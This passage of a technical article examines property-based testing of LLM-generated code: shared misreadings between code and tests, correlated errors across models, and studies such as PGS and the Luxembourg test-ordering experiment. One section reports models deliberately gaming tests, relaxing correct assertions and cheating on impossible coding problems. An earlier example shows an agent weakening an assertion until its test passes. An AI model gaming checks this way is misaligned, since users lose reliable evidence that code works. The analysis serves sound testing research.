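Even much stronger properties can miss a mistake. Suppose the agent checks that the blocks cover exactly the same times as the bookings, that no blocks strictly overlap, that the order of the bookings doesn't affect the result, and that merging the result again doesn't change it. These checks would catch most mistakes, but all four hold whether or not the function merges touching bookings.

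Mutation testing can reveal the gap. Mutation tools often replace < with <=, and in the fourth line of merge_intervals this change produces the correct function. The four properties hold for it too, so the mutant survives. A developer who looks at the mutant can see that the tests don't specify what should happen to touching bookings, and can check the request.

This doesn't work if the test uses slow_merge. The mutant that corrects the function disagrees with slow_merge on touching bookings, so the test kills it, and the mutation score goes up because the test rejected the right answer.

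### The generator rarely or never produces touching bookings

```python
times = st.integers(0, 1_000_000)
```

Now suppose the agent has written the right assertion, `a[1] < b[0]`. The test still needs a list with touching bookings to fail. If every list has five bookings and the generator draws times uniformly from N values, the probability that one particular booking ends exactly when another particular one starts is about 2/(3N). (It is less than 1/N because ends tend to be late and starts early.) Five bookings form 20 such ordered pairs, so for a million values the probability of a touching pair in one list is about

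20 × 2 / (3 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000133

Over 100 lists, this comes to about 0.13%. The chance of exposing the fault is only about 0.03%, because in roughly three out of four cases another booking covers the moment when the two meet, so the function merges all three anyway.

If the times run only from 0 to 10, more than half of the lists contain a touching pair, and roughly one list in six exposes the fault. A run of 100 lists is then almost certain to find it.

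Hypothesis doesn't draw uniformly, so these figures don't apply to it directly. According to Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution*, the library picks the ends of a range more often, mixes numbers of different sizes, and sometimes copies part of an earlier input elsewhere to find bugs that need two fields to be equal. Its chance of producing touching bookings is therefore probably much higher than 0.13%, though copying a whole booking gives only a duplicate.

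The same page recommends the most general strategy possible, because limits can exclude the values that trigger a bug. A range of 0 to 10 makes touching bookings common but would miss a fault that affects only large times. The agent can avoid this trade-off by keeping the wide range and using Hypothesis's @example decorator to test [1, 2] and [2, 3] in every run.

No choice of distribution helps if the test discards touching bookings:

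```python
assume(all(a[1] != b[0] for a in bookings for b in bookings))
```

An agent might add this line because it treats touching bookings as an unclear edge case. Agents in PBT-Bench often misused assume() like this. A developer can reveal either problem by using Hypothesis's event() function to count how many lists with touching bookings reach the assertion.

### The agent changes a correct property

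```diff
-        assert a[1] < b[0]
+        assert a[1] <= b[0]
```

In this case the agent writes the right assertion, perhaps because it recalls the interview exercise, and the generator produces touching bookings. Hypothesis reports [0, 1] and [1, 2] as a counterexample. The agent still treats these as separate bookings, so it judges the property too strict and adds an equals sign to the assertion. The test passes, and the finished file is identical to the one at the start of the example.

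The finished code and test contain no trace of the failure. To find it, somebody would have to look at the log of test runs or at earlier versions of the test, just as a developer would have needed the agent's report to learn about the ifftshift failure. The /hypothesis command has the same weakness, because the model rewrites the test whenever it classifies a failure as a false alarm.

A simple safeguard is to require the agent to show the user the counterexample before changing a failed assertion. The employee could say, without reading any code, whether [0, 1] and [1, 2] should count as one booking.

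### How often a fault goes undetected

A fault goes undetected when the code is wrong and the test misses it:

P(undetected fault) = P(code wrong) × P(test misses the fault | code wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the code is wrong 10% of the time, as in the first section's illustration, and that every error here comes from the agent misreading the request. If someone else writes the tests and independently makes the same misreading 10% of the time, 10% × 10% = 1% of requests end in an undetected fault. If the agent writes the tests itself and repeats its misreading 60% of the time, 10% × 60% = 6% of requests do.

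A pass on the self-written test is then much weaker evidence that the code is correct. If correct code always passes, a pass on the independent test lowers the probability that the code is wrong from 10% to about 1%, while a pass on the self-written test lowers it only to about 6%.

This calculation leaves out weak properties and poor generators, which can make a test miss a fault no matter who writes it. Suppose a test based on the right reading still misses 30% of faults. The self-written test then misses 60% + 40% × 30% = 72% of them, and the independent one misses 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%. As a result, 7.2% of requests end in an undetected fault with the self-written test and 3.7% with the independent one. A different author now cuts undetected faults by about half, rather than by five sixths, so independence helps more when the tests are good.

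The 60% is a guess and may well be too low, because *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) reports a fault detection effectiveness of only 14% for tests generated after faulty code.

### What a self-written oracle still catches

A self-written test can catch any fault that contradicts the agent's understanding of the task. If the agent had written `end` instead of `max(merged[-1][1], end)` in the fifth line, the function would merge the bookings [1, 10] and [2, 3] into [1, 3] and lose the time from 3 to 10. If the agent had forgotten to sort the bookings, the function would return only [5, 6] when given [5, 6] followed by [1, 2]. A check that the blocks cover the same times as the bookings would catch both mistakes, even if the agent is wrong about touching bookings.

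Crashes are even easier to catch, because a crash fails the test whatever the test asserts. A common way to write this function puts the first booking into the result before the loop starts, which raises an error if there are no bookings. Hypothesis soon tries an empty list, which triggers the error.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

One remedy for shared misreadings is to have somebody else write the oracle. How much this helps depends on how often two people make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) studied this question with human programmers. Its subject was N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. Some advocates also wanted to use it for testing, by running two versions on many inputs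 and assuming that the output is correct wherever they agree. This differential oracle fails in the same way as slow_merge if both versions contain the same mistake.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million.

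Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

For someone choosing an oracle, the more important figure is how often a second program fails when the first one does. By a rough calculation from Knight and Leveson's tables, when a Virginia program failed on a test, the average California program also failed about 2.5% of the time. That is 30 times the California programs' overall failure rate, so the failures were far from independent. Even so, comparing the Virginia programs with a randomly chosen California program would have exposed at least 97% of the Virginia programs' failures.

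The choice of program made a big difference. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests. One California program also failed on all of those tests, while eight other California programs failed on none of them.

The count of faults is less encouraging than the count of failed tests, because about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe came from misconceptions. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think ambiguities in the specification had caused any of the shared faults.

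The unshared faults they describe were slips, such as writing y[i] where the program needed y[j]. A self-written oracle could catch a slip like this, but only if a test input triggered it. The wrong index made the program fail on 1,297 of the million tests, so 100 random inputs would have exposed it about 12% of the time.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to some proponents of N-version programming who criticised it. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that the method doesn't work, only that it may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies.

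### Programs and answers from different models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models from several companies. The agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification. Of these, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 also passed all of a million more. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

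Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Switching to another agent often didn't help. Both programs failed at least one test in 158 pairs of programs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed exactly the same tests. But every program from OpenAI's agent, Codex, that passed the initial tests also passed the later ones, so comparison with one of them would have exposed the mistake.

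Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, which they consider strong evidence for the method. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Two programs from the same model are even more likely to share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems and let groups of three programs vote. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that included different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference. If tests behave like programs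 in this respect, rewording the prompt for the same model is a poor substitute for asking another model to write the second test. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, and the touching bookings in this example are an edge case.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This matches the 60% in the calculation above only by coincidence, because that figure was the chance that a test repeats the misreading whenever the code is wrong, while the paper's figure covers only questions that both models got wrong.

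Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if this pattern still holds, a second model becomes less useful for catching the remaining ones as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate for legal questions, where on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% figure probably overstates how often models make the same mistake in code, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers and a program can be wrong in many ways.

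### Mistakes and deliberate gaming

The agent in the example misunderstood the request, but a model that is only trying to get a test to pass can use the same five routes deliberately, for instance by relaxing an assertion it knows is correct. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged it. These problems have no honest solution, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower. The code and the test can look the same whether the agent made a mistake or cheated, but the remedies differ. An agent that made a mistake will probably correct the code once the employee points out that touching bookings count as one. A model that is gaming the test may already know this, so the employee needs a test that the model can't change.

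## Property-Generated Solver: properties used to correct generated code

In the worked example, the agent's code and test contained the same misreading. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that properties can avoid this problem. It presents Property-Generated Solver (PGS), in which a language model writes a program, tests it against properties it has also written, and uses the failures to correct the program. The 2026 version, retitled *PGS*, adds newer models and harder benchmarks.

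### One round of the loop

PGS has a Generator, which writes the code, and a Tester, which checks it. In the main experiments, the same model plays both roles. Each problem has a description and usually a few public tests, which are example inputs with their correct outputs. The benchmark keeps further tests hidden for grading.

1. The Generator writes a program from the description.
2. The Tester writes up to five properties as Python functions. Each takes the program's input and output and returns True or False.
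3. The Tester discards any function that rejects a correct output from the public tests. A function should also reject known wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program.
4. The Tester writes a script that produces 20 random inputs, which does the job of a Hypothesis strategy.
5. The Generator inserts the checks into the program as assertions and runs it on the public tests and the random inputs.
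6. If anything fails, the Tester picks the shortest input that violates a property and sends it back with the error. The Generator then rewrites the program.

The cycle repeats until the program passes every check, up to a limit of five rounds. Hypothesis shrinks a failing input by constructing simpler ones, but PGS only chooses among the failing inputs it already has.

The Tester's property prompt includes the candidate program in the 2025 paper, but in the revision it contains only the problem description and an example of a correct input and output. The model still reads the program when it inserts the assertions, and some assertions in the published examples refer to the program's own variables, so the two roles are not fully separate.

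### The "cycle of self-deception"

He et al. use this phrase for tests that share the faults of the code they check. Their example is a HumanEval problem that asks for a number's prime factors, such as [2, 2, 3] for 12. A model that forgets that a prime can occur more than once may write both faulty code and a test that expects [2, 3]. They suggest testing instead that the factors multiply to the original number and that they are in order. The answer [2, 3] fails because 2 × 3 is 6, and this check doesn't require knowing the prime factors of 12.

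(The faulty program in the paper actually returns [2, 3, 4, 6], because it records every number below 12 that divides 12. The mistaken example test would therefore have failed too. The argument doesn't depend on this slip.)

The agents in PBT-Bench also often got the expected outputs of example tests wrong. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to colour a large graph with as few colours as possible so that no two neighbouring nodes match, but a few lines of code can check that no neighbours match. A property taken from the problem description needn't repeat a mistake in the solution method, though a misreading of the description can still affect both the property and the solution.

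But the easy property often leaves out the hard part of the problem. Giving every node its own colour passes the graph check but uses as many colours as possible. A function that returns [12] for 12 passes both factorisation properties, because neither requires the factors to be prime. Li, Liu and colleagues warn in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that weak properties like these give "a false sense of security". In their system, PROBE, an agent searches for wrong programs that satisfy a property, so that the property can be made stricter.

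### Rules for problems the model can't solve

He et al. tested whether checks are easier to write than solutions by comparing the two on LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming-contest problems. The figures below match their results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest model in the study.

| Difficulty | Correct program at the first attempt | Accurate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% |
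| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% |

If both columns are shares of problems, the model wrote an accurate check but no correct program for at least 47.8% of the hard problems. That is good evidence that a model can state a true rule about an answer it can't find. In a similar comparison, the revision reports 87.0% for verification and 63.0% for code generation.

But the two columns are measured by different standards. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. The 2025 paper calls the other figure the model's accuracy in formulating checks, but doesn't define an accurate check. If a check only has to accept correct outputs, a function that always returns True would count as accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model could recognise a fully correct solution to half of the hard problems. Even by the paper's standard, about half of the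 model's checks for hard problems were wrong.

### Results against example tests

The revised paper covers six models and compares PGS with several other ways of correcting code. Self-Debug, one of the best of these, has the model explain its program and repair it using feedback from the public tests. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems for which the final program passes all hidden tests, for Qwen2.5-Coder and for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that Anthropic has since superseded. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and CodeContest contains contest problems.

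| Benchmark | Model | No correction | Self-Debug | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 87.8% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.4% | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| MBPP | Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
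| CodeContest | Qwen2.5-Coder | 14.4% | 17.3% | 22.4% |
| CodeContest | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

PGS had the highest score for all six models on all four benchmarks, but some of its leads are small. With Claude on HumanEval, it leads by 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164, and with Qwen on LiveCodeBench, its lead is within the variation between runs. Its leads on CodeContest are more convincing. According to the abstract of *PGS*, the method fixes 1.4 to 1.6 times as many bugs as the strongest debugging methods.

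PGS has plenty of room to improve on the public tests for hard contest problems. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, 18.1% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's first programs passed the public tests, but only 1.1% passed the hidden ones. So about 94% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, and a loop that relies only on those tests would accept them.

He and colleagues also looked at LiveCodeBench problems that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed at first but could solve when it received feedback from the hidden tests. With feedback from public tests, the model solved 46.6% of these problems. Adding property tests raised this to 75.9%.

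These comparisons don't isolate the effect of properties, because PGS also runs the program on 20 more inputs than Self-Debug does. A fairer baseline would use the same loop with model-written example tests instead of properties. The closest method tested is Code-T, which has the model write tests but uses them to choose among several programs, not to repair one. It scored 68.2% with Claude on LiveCodeBench, well below PGS.

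### Why the shortest counterexample helps

The most informative ablation changes only which failing input the Generator receives. In the 2025 version, He and colleagues ranked the failures in three ways and tried the smallest, the median and the largest each time. The scores are for DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench:

| Ranked by | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 74.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
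| Running time | 73.3% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Lines of code the input reaches | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

Small inputs were better on every measure, and short inputs also used the fewest tokens. This goes against the common preference in software testing for inputs that reach as much code as possible. He et al. suggest that the model debugs by following the program step by step, as a person might, and loses track when the input is long.

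Self-Debug scored 72.5% in the same version of the study. PGS scored lower when the Generator received a failing input of median or maximum length, so its lead over Self-Debug on this benchmark depended on the short counterexamples. The differences are only a few points, and scores in the revised paper vary by about two points between runs. Still, the new title's emphasis on minimal feedback fits this result.

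### A string of zeros and ones

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make all the characters in a string of 0s and 1s equal with the fewest character inversions. Each move inverts any number of characters at the start or the end of the string. For 001, the best move inverts only the last character, for a total of one inversion.

The solution is to look at each place where two neighbouring characters differ. Inverting everything on one side of that place makes the two equal and leaves all other neighbouring pairs as they were. The program therefore adds up the length of the shorter side at each such place:

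```python
def minimum_cost(s):
    n = len(s)
    return sum(min(i + 1, n - (i + 1))
               for i in range(n - 1) if s[i] != s[i + 1])
```

The model's first attempt was more complicated and had two bugs. It kept two running totals, cost0 for turning the string into 0s and cost1 for turning it into 1s, with cost1 starting at infinity. When inverting from the right, it counted one character too many, so it returned 2 instead of 1 for 001. It also sometimes counted the last stretch of equal characters twice, so it returned 2 instead of 1 for 10.

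The model inserted assertions that the result is never negative, that it is positive if the string contains both characters, and that cost0 and cost1 are finite. The first two are true but too weak to reject either wrong answer. The program failed on 0011 with the message "cost0 must be finite".

But the faulty program correctly returns 2 for 0011, so the assertion's failure is a false alarm. The assertion fails because one of the two running costs is always infinite, and it would fail on every string that contains both characters, whether the result is right or wrong. The problem description doesn't mention the running costs, so the assertion isn't a property of the problem.

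The Generator then wrote a much simpler program that uses the correct method. The error may have helped by casting doubt on the two running costs, but asking the model to try again might have worked just as well.

A metamorphic property would have exposed the faults directly. Reversing the string can't change the cost, because moves from the left and from the right cost the same:

```python
@given(st.text("01"))
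def test_reversal(s):
    assert minimum_cost(s) == minimum_cost(s[::-1])
```

The faulty program returns 1 for 01 and 2 for 10, so this test fails. A model could write the test without knowing how to solve the problem, which is why He and colleagues expect properties to help.

The paper's other example shows this better. Players pass a ball k times in a fixed pattern, and the program has to find the starting player who gives the largest total of player numbers. The published solution allows for values of k far too large to simulate pass by pass, so the program needs a shortcut. The model got the shortcut wrong, but it also wrote a simple simulation and required the two to agree whenever k was at most 100. For one input, the simulation correctly gave 4 and the shortcut gave 5.

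### Using a different model as the Tester

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, a different model of similar ability should make a better Tester. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B have similar scores on MBPP before any correction, 73.8% and 73.1%. When He and colleagues used each model to test DeepSeek-R1's programs, the final score was 87.2% both times.

In other combinations, the result mostly followed the Tester's ability. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 40.0% on LiveCodeBench when it tested its own programs, 38.7% with the weaker DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as the Tester, and 42.7% with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-30B was a surprisingly good Tester for a weaker programmer. With its help, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.1% on LiveCodeBench, almost the same as the 76.5% it reached alone.

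He and colleagues conclude that the properties are independent enough to break the cycle of self-deception. On these benchmarks, at least, a model doesn't seem much worse at testing its own programs than another model would be. But changing the Tester can't reveal mistakes that both models make, like those in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

The benchmark problems are also clearer than many ordinary requests. Most are self-contained, with a full description and examples of correct answers, so the difficulty lies in finding a method rather than in understanding the task.

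SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from open-source projects, is closer to ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.2% on it with PGS, compared with 65.5% with SWE-agent, an existing coding agent. The improvement is encouraging, but the scores don't show whether any of it came from correcting misread requests.

### What wrong properties do to correct programs

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 18% of the checks were wrong on easy problems, 37% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones. The public tests filter out only the wrong checks that reject one of the few known correct answers.

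A wrong check that survives can reject a correct program. The agent in Agentic-PBT would then investigate whether the property was wrong. PGS instead gives the Generator its program under the heading "Buggy Code" and asks for a corrected version. If the Generator changes a correct program to satisfy a wrong property, the change may well break the program.

The published fix rates don't show how often this happens, because they are net figures. He and colleagues divide the gain in pass@1 by the share of problems the model failed at first. A loop that repairs ten programs and breaks five therefore has the same fix rate as one that repairs five and breaks none. With Claude on HumanEval, only 0.9% of the programs failed at the end, so the loop can't have broken more than that. On LiveCodeBench, 24.5% failed at the end, which makes this limit too loose to be useful. The gains show only that the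 loop repaired more programs than it broke.

In the 2025 version's results for DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench, wrong answers fell from 25.3% to 10.5% with PGS, while runtime errors, which include failed assertions, rose from 4.6% to 11.8%. He and colleagues attribute the rise to hidden mistakes that the assertions exposed. That probably explains many of the errors, but a correct program with a wrong assertion would also count as a runtime error.

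The remaining wrong answers matter more to someone who relies on a passing result. Of the final programs that finished in time without an error, about one in eight (10.5 in every 85) still gave a wrong answer. The loop may have detected some of these through a failed public test, but the others had satisfied every property the model wrote.

### Properties and unit tests on the same programs

*From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025), an earlier study at Virginia Tech, also compared properties with unit tests. It used StarCoder and CodeLlama, which were already old models. The models listed properties for 200 problems from HumanEval and MBPP and then wrote programs. Bose sorted the properties by hand and turned them into Hypothesis tests.

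On MBPP, 52% of StarCoder's programs passed all their property tests, while its pass@10 on the unit tests was 58.8%. Bose concludes that unit tests overestimate correctness. But pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten programs passes, so it is naturally higher than the rate for single programs. StarCoder's pass@1 was 49.1%, lower than its 52% on the property tests. CodeLlama's figures support the conclusion better, since 48% of its programs passed the property tests and its pass@1 was 53.5%.

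*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues) gives stronger evidence because its property tests were run on programs that had already passed the unit tests. The programs came from GPT-4 and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of them failed a model-written property test. The rates were similar when other models wrote the tests, so they don't seem to depend on whether a model tests its own code.

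These rates may include false alarms. When Holloway and colleagues checked the failures by hand, 26% of them exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Hidden tests based on a faulty solution can reject a correct program, so some of the programs PGS appeared to get wrong may have been right.

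## An experiment on writing tests before or after the code

Michael Konstantinou, Florian Tambon and Mike Papadakis, of the University of Luxembourg, varied what a model could see when it wrote tests, whereas He and colleagues varied which model tested a program. In their July 2026 paper, *On the risk of coding before testing*, a model writes tests for a faulty program either in the conversation that produced the program or in a new one that contains only the task description. The tests are unit tests with fixed inputs and expected outputs, not properties, but the experiment measures the problem of the self-written oracle more directly than the studies described so far.

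### How the researchers chose the faulty programs

The tasks came from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more tests), MBPP, and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 harder Python tasks that use 139 libraries. Each task has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests. Five models each wrote ten solutions per task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. None was among the strongest models available in mid-2026.

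The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing and gave at least one wrong answer. They dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, because such faults are too easy to find. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The paper's text doesn't give the number of programs left. It also doesn't make clear whether the researchers kept one program per task for each model or one per task for all five models to share. If the models shared programs, a model would sometimes have been testing another model's program, inserted into the conversation as its own.

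Each model could rerun its tests and repair errors that stopped them from compiling, but it couldn't rewrite an assertion in response to a test failure. As in PBT-Bench, a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

### What happens when the model sees the code

The researchers first gave each model the description, the code, or both, always in a new conversation. All five models detected the most faults with the description alone. Adding the code lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and replacing the description with the code lowered it by 15.1. Adding the description to the code therefore raised detection by only about 2 points, and this gain wasn't statistically significant for any model. The models apparently took their expected results from the code even when the description contradicted it.

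The experiment then tested three prompting techniques that might reduce the effect while still showing the model the code. In summarisation, the model describes the code in words before it writes the tests. In chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasons about the expected behaviour. In chain-of-verification, it writes the tests, answers questions designed to reveal mistakes in them, and then corrects them.

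Finally, the researchers imitated an ordinary coding session. The user gave the task, the faulty program appeared as the model's answer, and the user then asked for tests. The table shows the drop in percentage points for each setting, compared with tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code | Summarisation | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
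|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, and none of the three techniques helped much. Summarisation did slightly worse than showing the code, perhaps because a summary of a faulty program presents the fault as intended behaviour. Built-in reasoning didn't help either, as GPT-5-mini used it and lost about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which didn't.

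The paper gives averages of 13.4 points for the chain-of-thought column and 11.7 for the last column, but the figures in those columns average 14.4 and 12.7. There is probably a misprint, though correcting it wouldn't change the conclusion.

The loss was about the same whether the model saw the code in a new conversation or had "written" it earlier in the same one. This suggests that the harm comes from seeing the code, and that being its author adds little.

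### Of 100 faulty programs, 75 or 86 go unnoticed

Overall, tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Seeing the code therefore reduced the detection rate by almost half. But most faults escaped in both cases, so the share that escaped rose only from 75% to about 86%.

Passing the tests is weak evidence in both cases that a program is correct. Suppose, as in the worked example, that one program in ten is wrong and that correct programs always pass. A pass then lowers the probability that the program is wrong from 10% to 7.7% if the tests were written from the description, and to 8.7% if they were written after the code.

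These numbers apply to faults that the researchers selected for being hard to find, and a typical fault is easier. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had five models write 360 programs for 24 HumanEval problems and kept all 22 faulty ones. Each model then tested its own programs without seeing the code, with a prompt that told it to include edge cases. The tests caught 14 of the 22 faults, or 64%. The sample is small, and most of the models were stronger than those in the Luxembourg experiment, so the selection of hard faults probably explains only part of the gap between the two results.

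Haeri and Ghelichi also counted false alarms, which Konstantinou and his colleagues' detection rate leaves out. The three Claude models' tests rejected 38 of the 202 correct programs, or 19%.

Tests written from a description are still not good enough to rely on. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which also focused on hard faults in model-written code, reaches the same conclusion. Writing the oracles from a natural-language specification improved fault detection, but a person still had to check the oracles.

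### Why most faults escape even without the code in view

Tests written from the description alone ran 96% to 99% of the lines, about the same as tests written from both the description and the code, so the missed faults weren't due to large parts of the programs going unexecuted. The number of tests doesn't explain the results either. With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults.

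The researchers also measured how often a test triggers a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs where the test checks them. A test can trigger a fault without detecting it if its assertion is wrong, for example because it expects the faulty output or one that neither program gives. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. So the tests written with the code in view often triggered the fault but had a wrong assertion. The researchers think the quality of the assertions is the likely explanation, but they didn't examine the assertions.

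The triggering rate still can't distinguish a misreading of the task from a poor choice of inputs. A model that wrongly treats touching bookings as non-overlapping has no reason to test a pair of them. The fault then counts as untriggered, although the cause is a misreading.

Selecting programs that the model got wrong makes shared misreadings more likely. The task description may be unclear or concern something the model tends to misunderstand, and the same model then has to write tests from it. Some of the "faulty" programs may even have been right, because the experiment treats the reference solutions as correct, and benchmark solutions sometimes contain bugs. This is more likely for programs that disagree with the reference on only one or two tests, and the researchers deliberately kept programs with few failures.

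A further experiment suggests that the models didn't depend on the precise wording of the task. The researchers weakened the MBPP descriptions in three ways, such as by using vaguer words. Tests written from the weakened descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. Some models even did better with the weakened descriptions than with the originals.

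The experiment never had a different model write tests from the description, so it can't show how many of the 75 surviving faults an independent author would have caught.

### Order of work as a remedy

The experiment didn't really vary whether tests were written before or after the code, although the paper's title recommends writing them first. In what the paper calls the test-driven workflow, a model wrote tests in a new conversation, and the researchers ran them on a faulty program that already existed. The same tests would detect just as much if a model wrote them after the code without having seen it.

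If one agent writes the tests and then the code in a single conversation, it can't copy expected values from code that doesn't exist yet. But if it misreads the request, it can write a wrong test and then code that passes it. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens.

Agents also don't always write tests and code in the order they are told to. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes trials of test-driven development, which requires writing each test before the code that makes it pass. Agents often wrote the implementation first, or didn't run a new test to see it fail before writing the code. One prompt eventually worked well enough with Claude Sonnet, though every session still had some of these lapses.

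It is more reliable to start a new conversation, give the model only the request, and have it write the tests without access to the code. The coding agent shouldn't be able to edit those tests. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had already found that a description alone can work better than incorrect code. For bugs written by people, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also recommends removing the code from the prompt rather than adding documentation beside it.

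Hiding the code may be unnecessary if the test writer has detailed enough rules. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write tests for 24 faulty programs, with and without seeing the code. When the model had only a short request, its tests caught 7 faults without the code and none with it. When it also had a written list of rules that covered the edge cases, its tests caught all 24 with or without the code. The descriptions in the Luxembourg experiment did much less to counteract the effect of seeing the code, perhaps because they left the model to work out more of the edge cases.

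It is less clear how much any of this improves the finished software. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared prompts that encourage agents to write tests with prompts that discourage it, on 2,000 pairs of runs. The choice of prompt did not significantly change how many tasks any of the four models solved. The prompts didn't always change what the agents did, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. Still, we would expect this result if agents' own tests seldom reveal their mistakes.

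### What should carry over to properties

A unit test needs an expected value for each input, and code in view offers an easy way to get one. Consider a function that should return the median of a list. If the list has an even number of elements, the median is the average of the middle two, but this version returns the larger of them:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
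```

For [1, 2, 3, 4], the right answer is 2.5 and the function returns 3. A model that works out the expected value by following the code will write a test that expects 3. A property can avoid the expected value altogether. For example, changing the sign of every element should change the sign of the median:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_negation(xs):
    assert median([-x for x in xs]) == -median(xs)
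```

On [0, 1], the faulty function returns 1. On [0, −1], it returns 0 instead of −1, so the test fails. The model could have written this test even after seeing the code, because the rule holds for any median and there is no number to copy. This part of the Luxembourg result may therefore be weaker for properties. PBT-Bench also suggests this, since wrong expected results caused a much smaller share of the sampled failures when the prompt asked for property tests.

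But a model can also copy a rule from the code, as with the quicksort that drops duplicates. Here it may conclude that the median is always an element of the list:

```python
    assert median(xs) in xs
```

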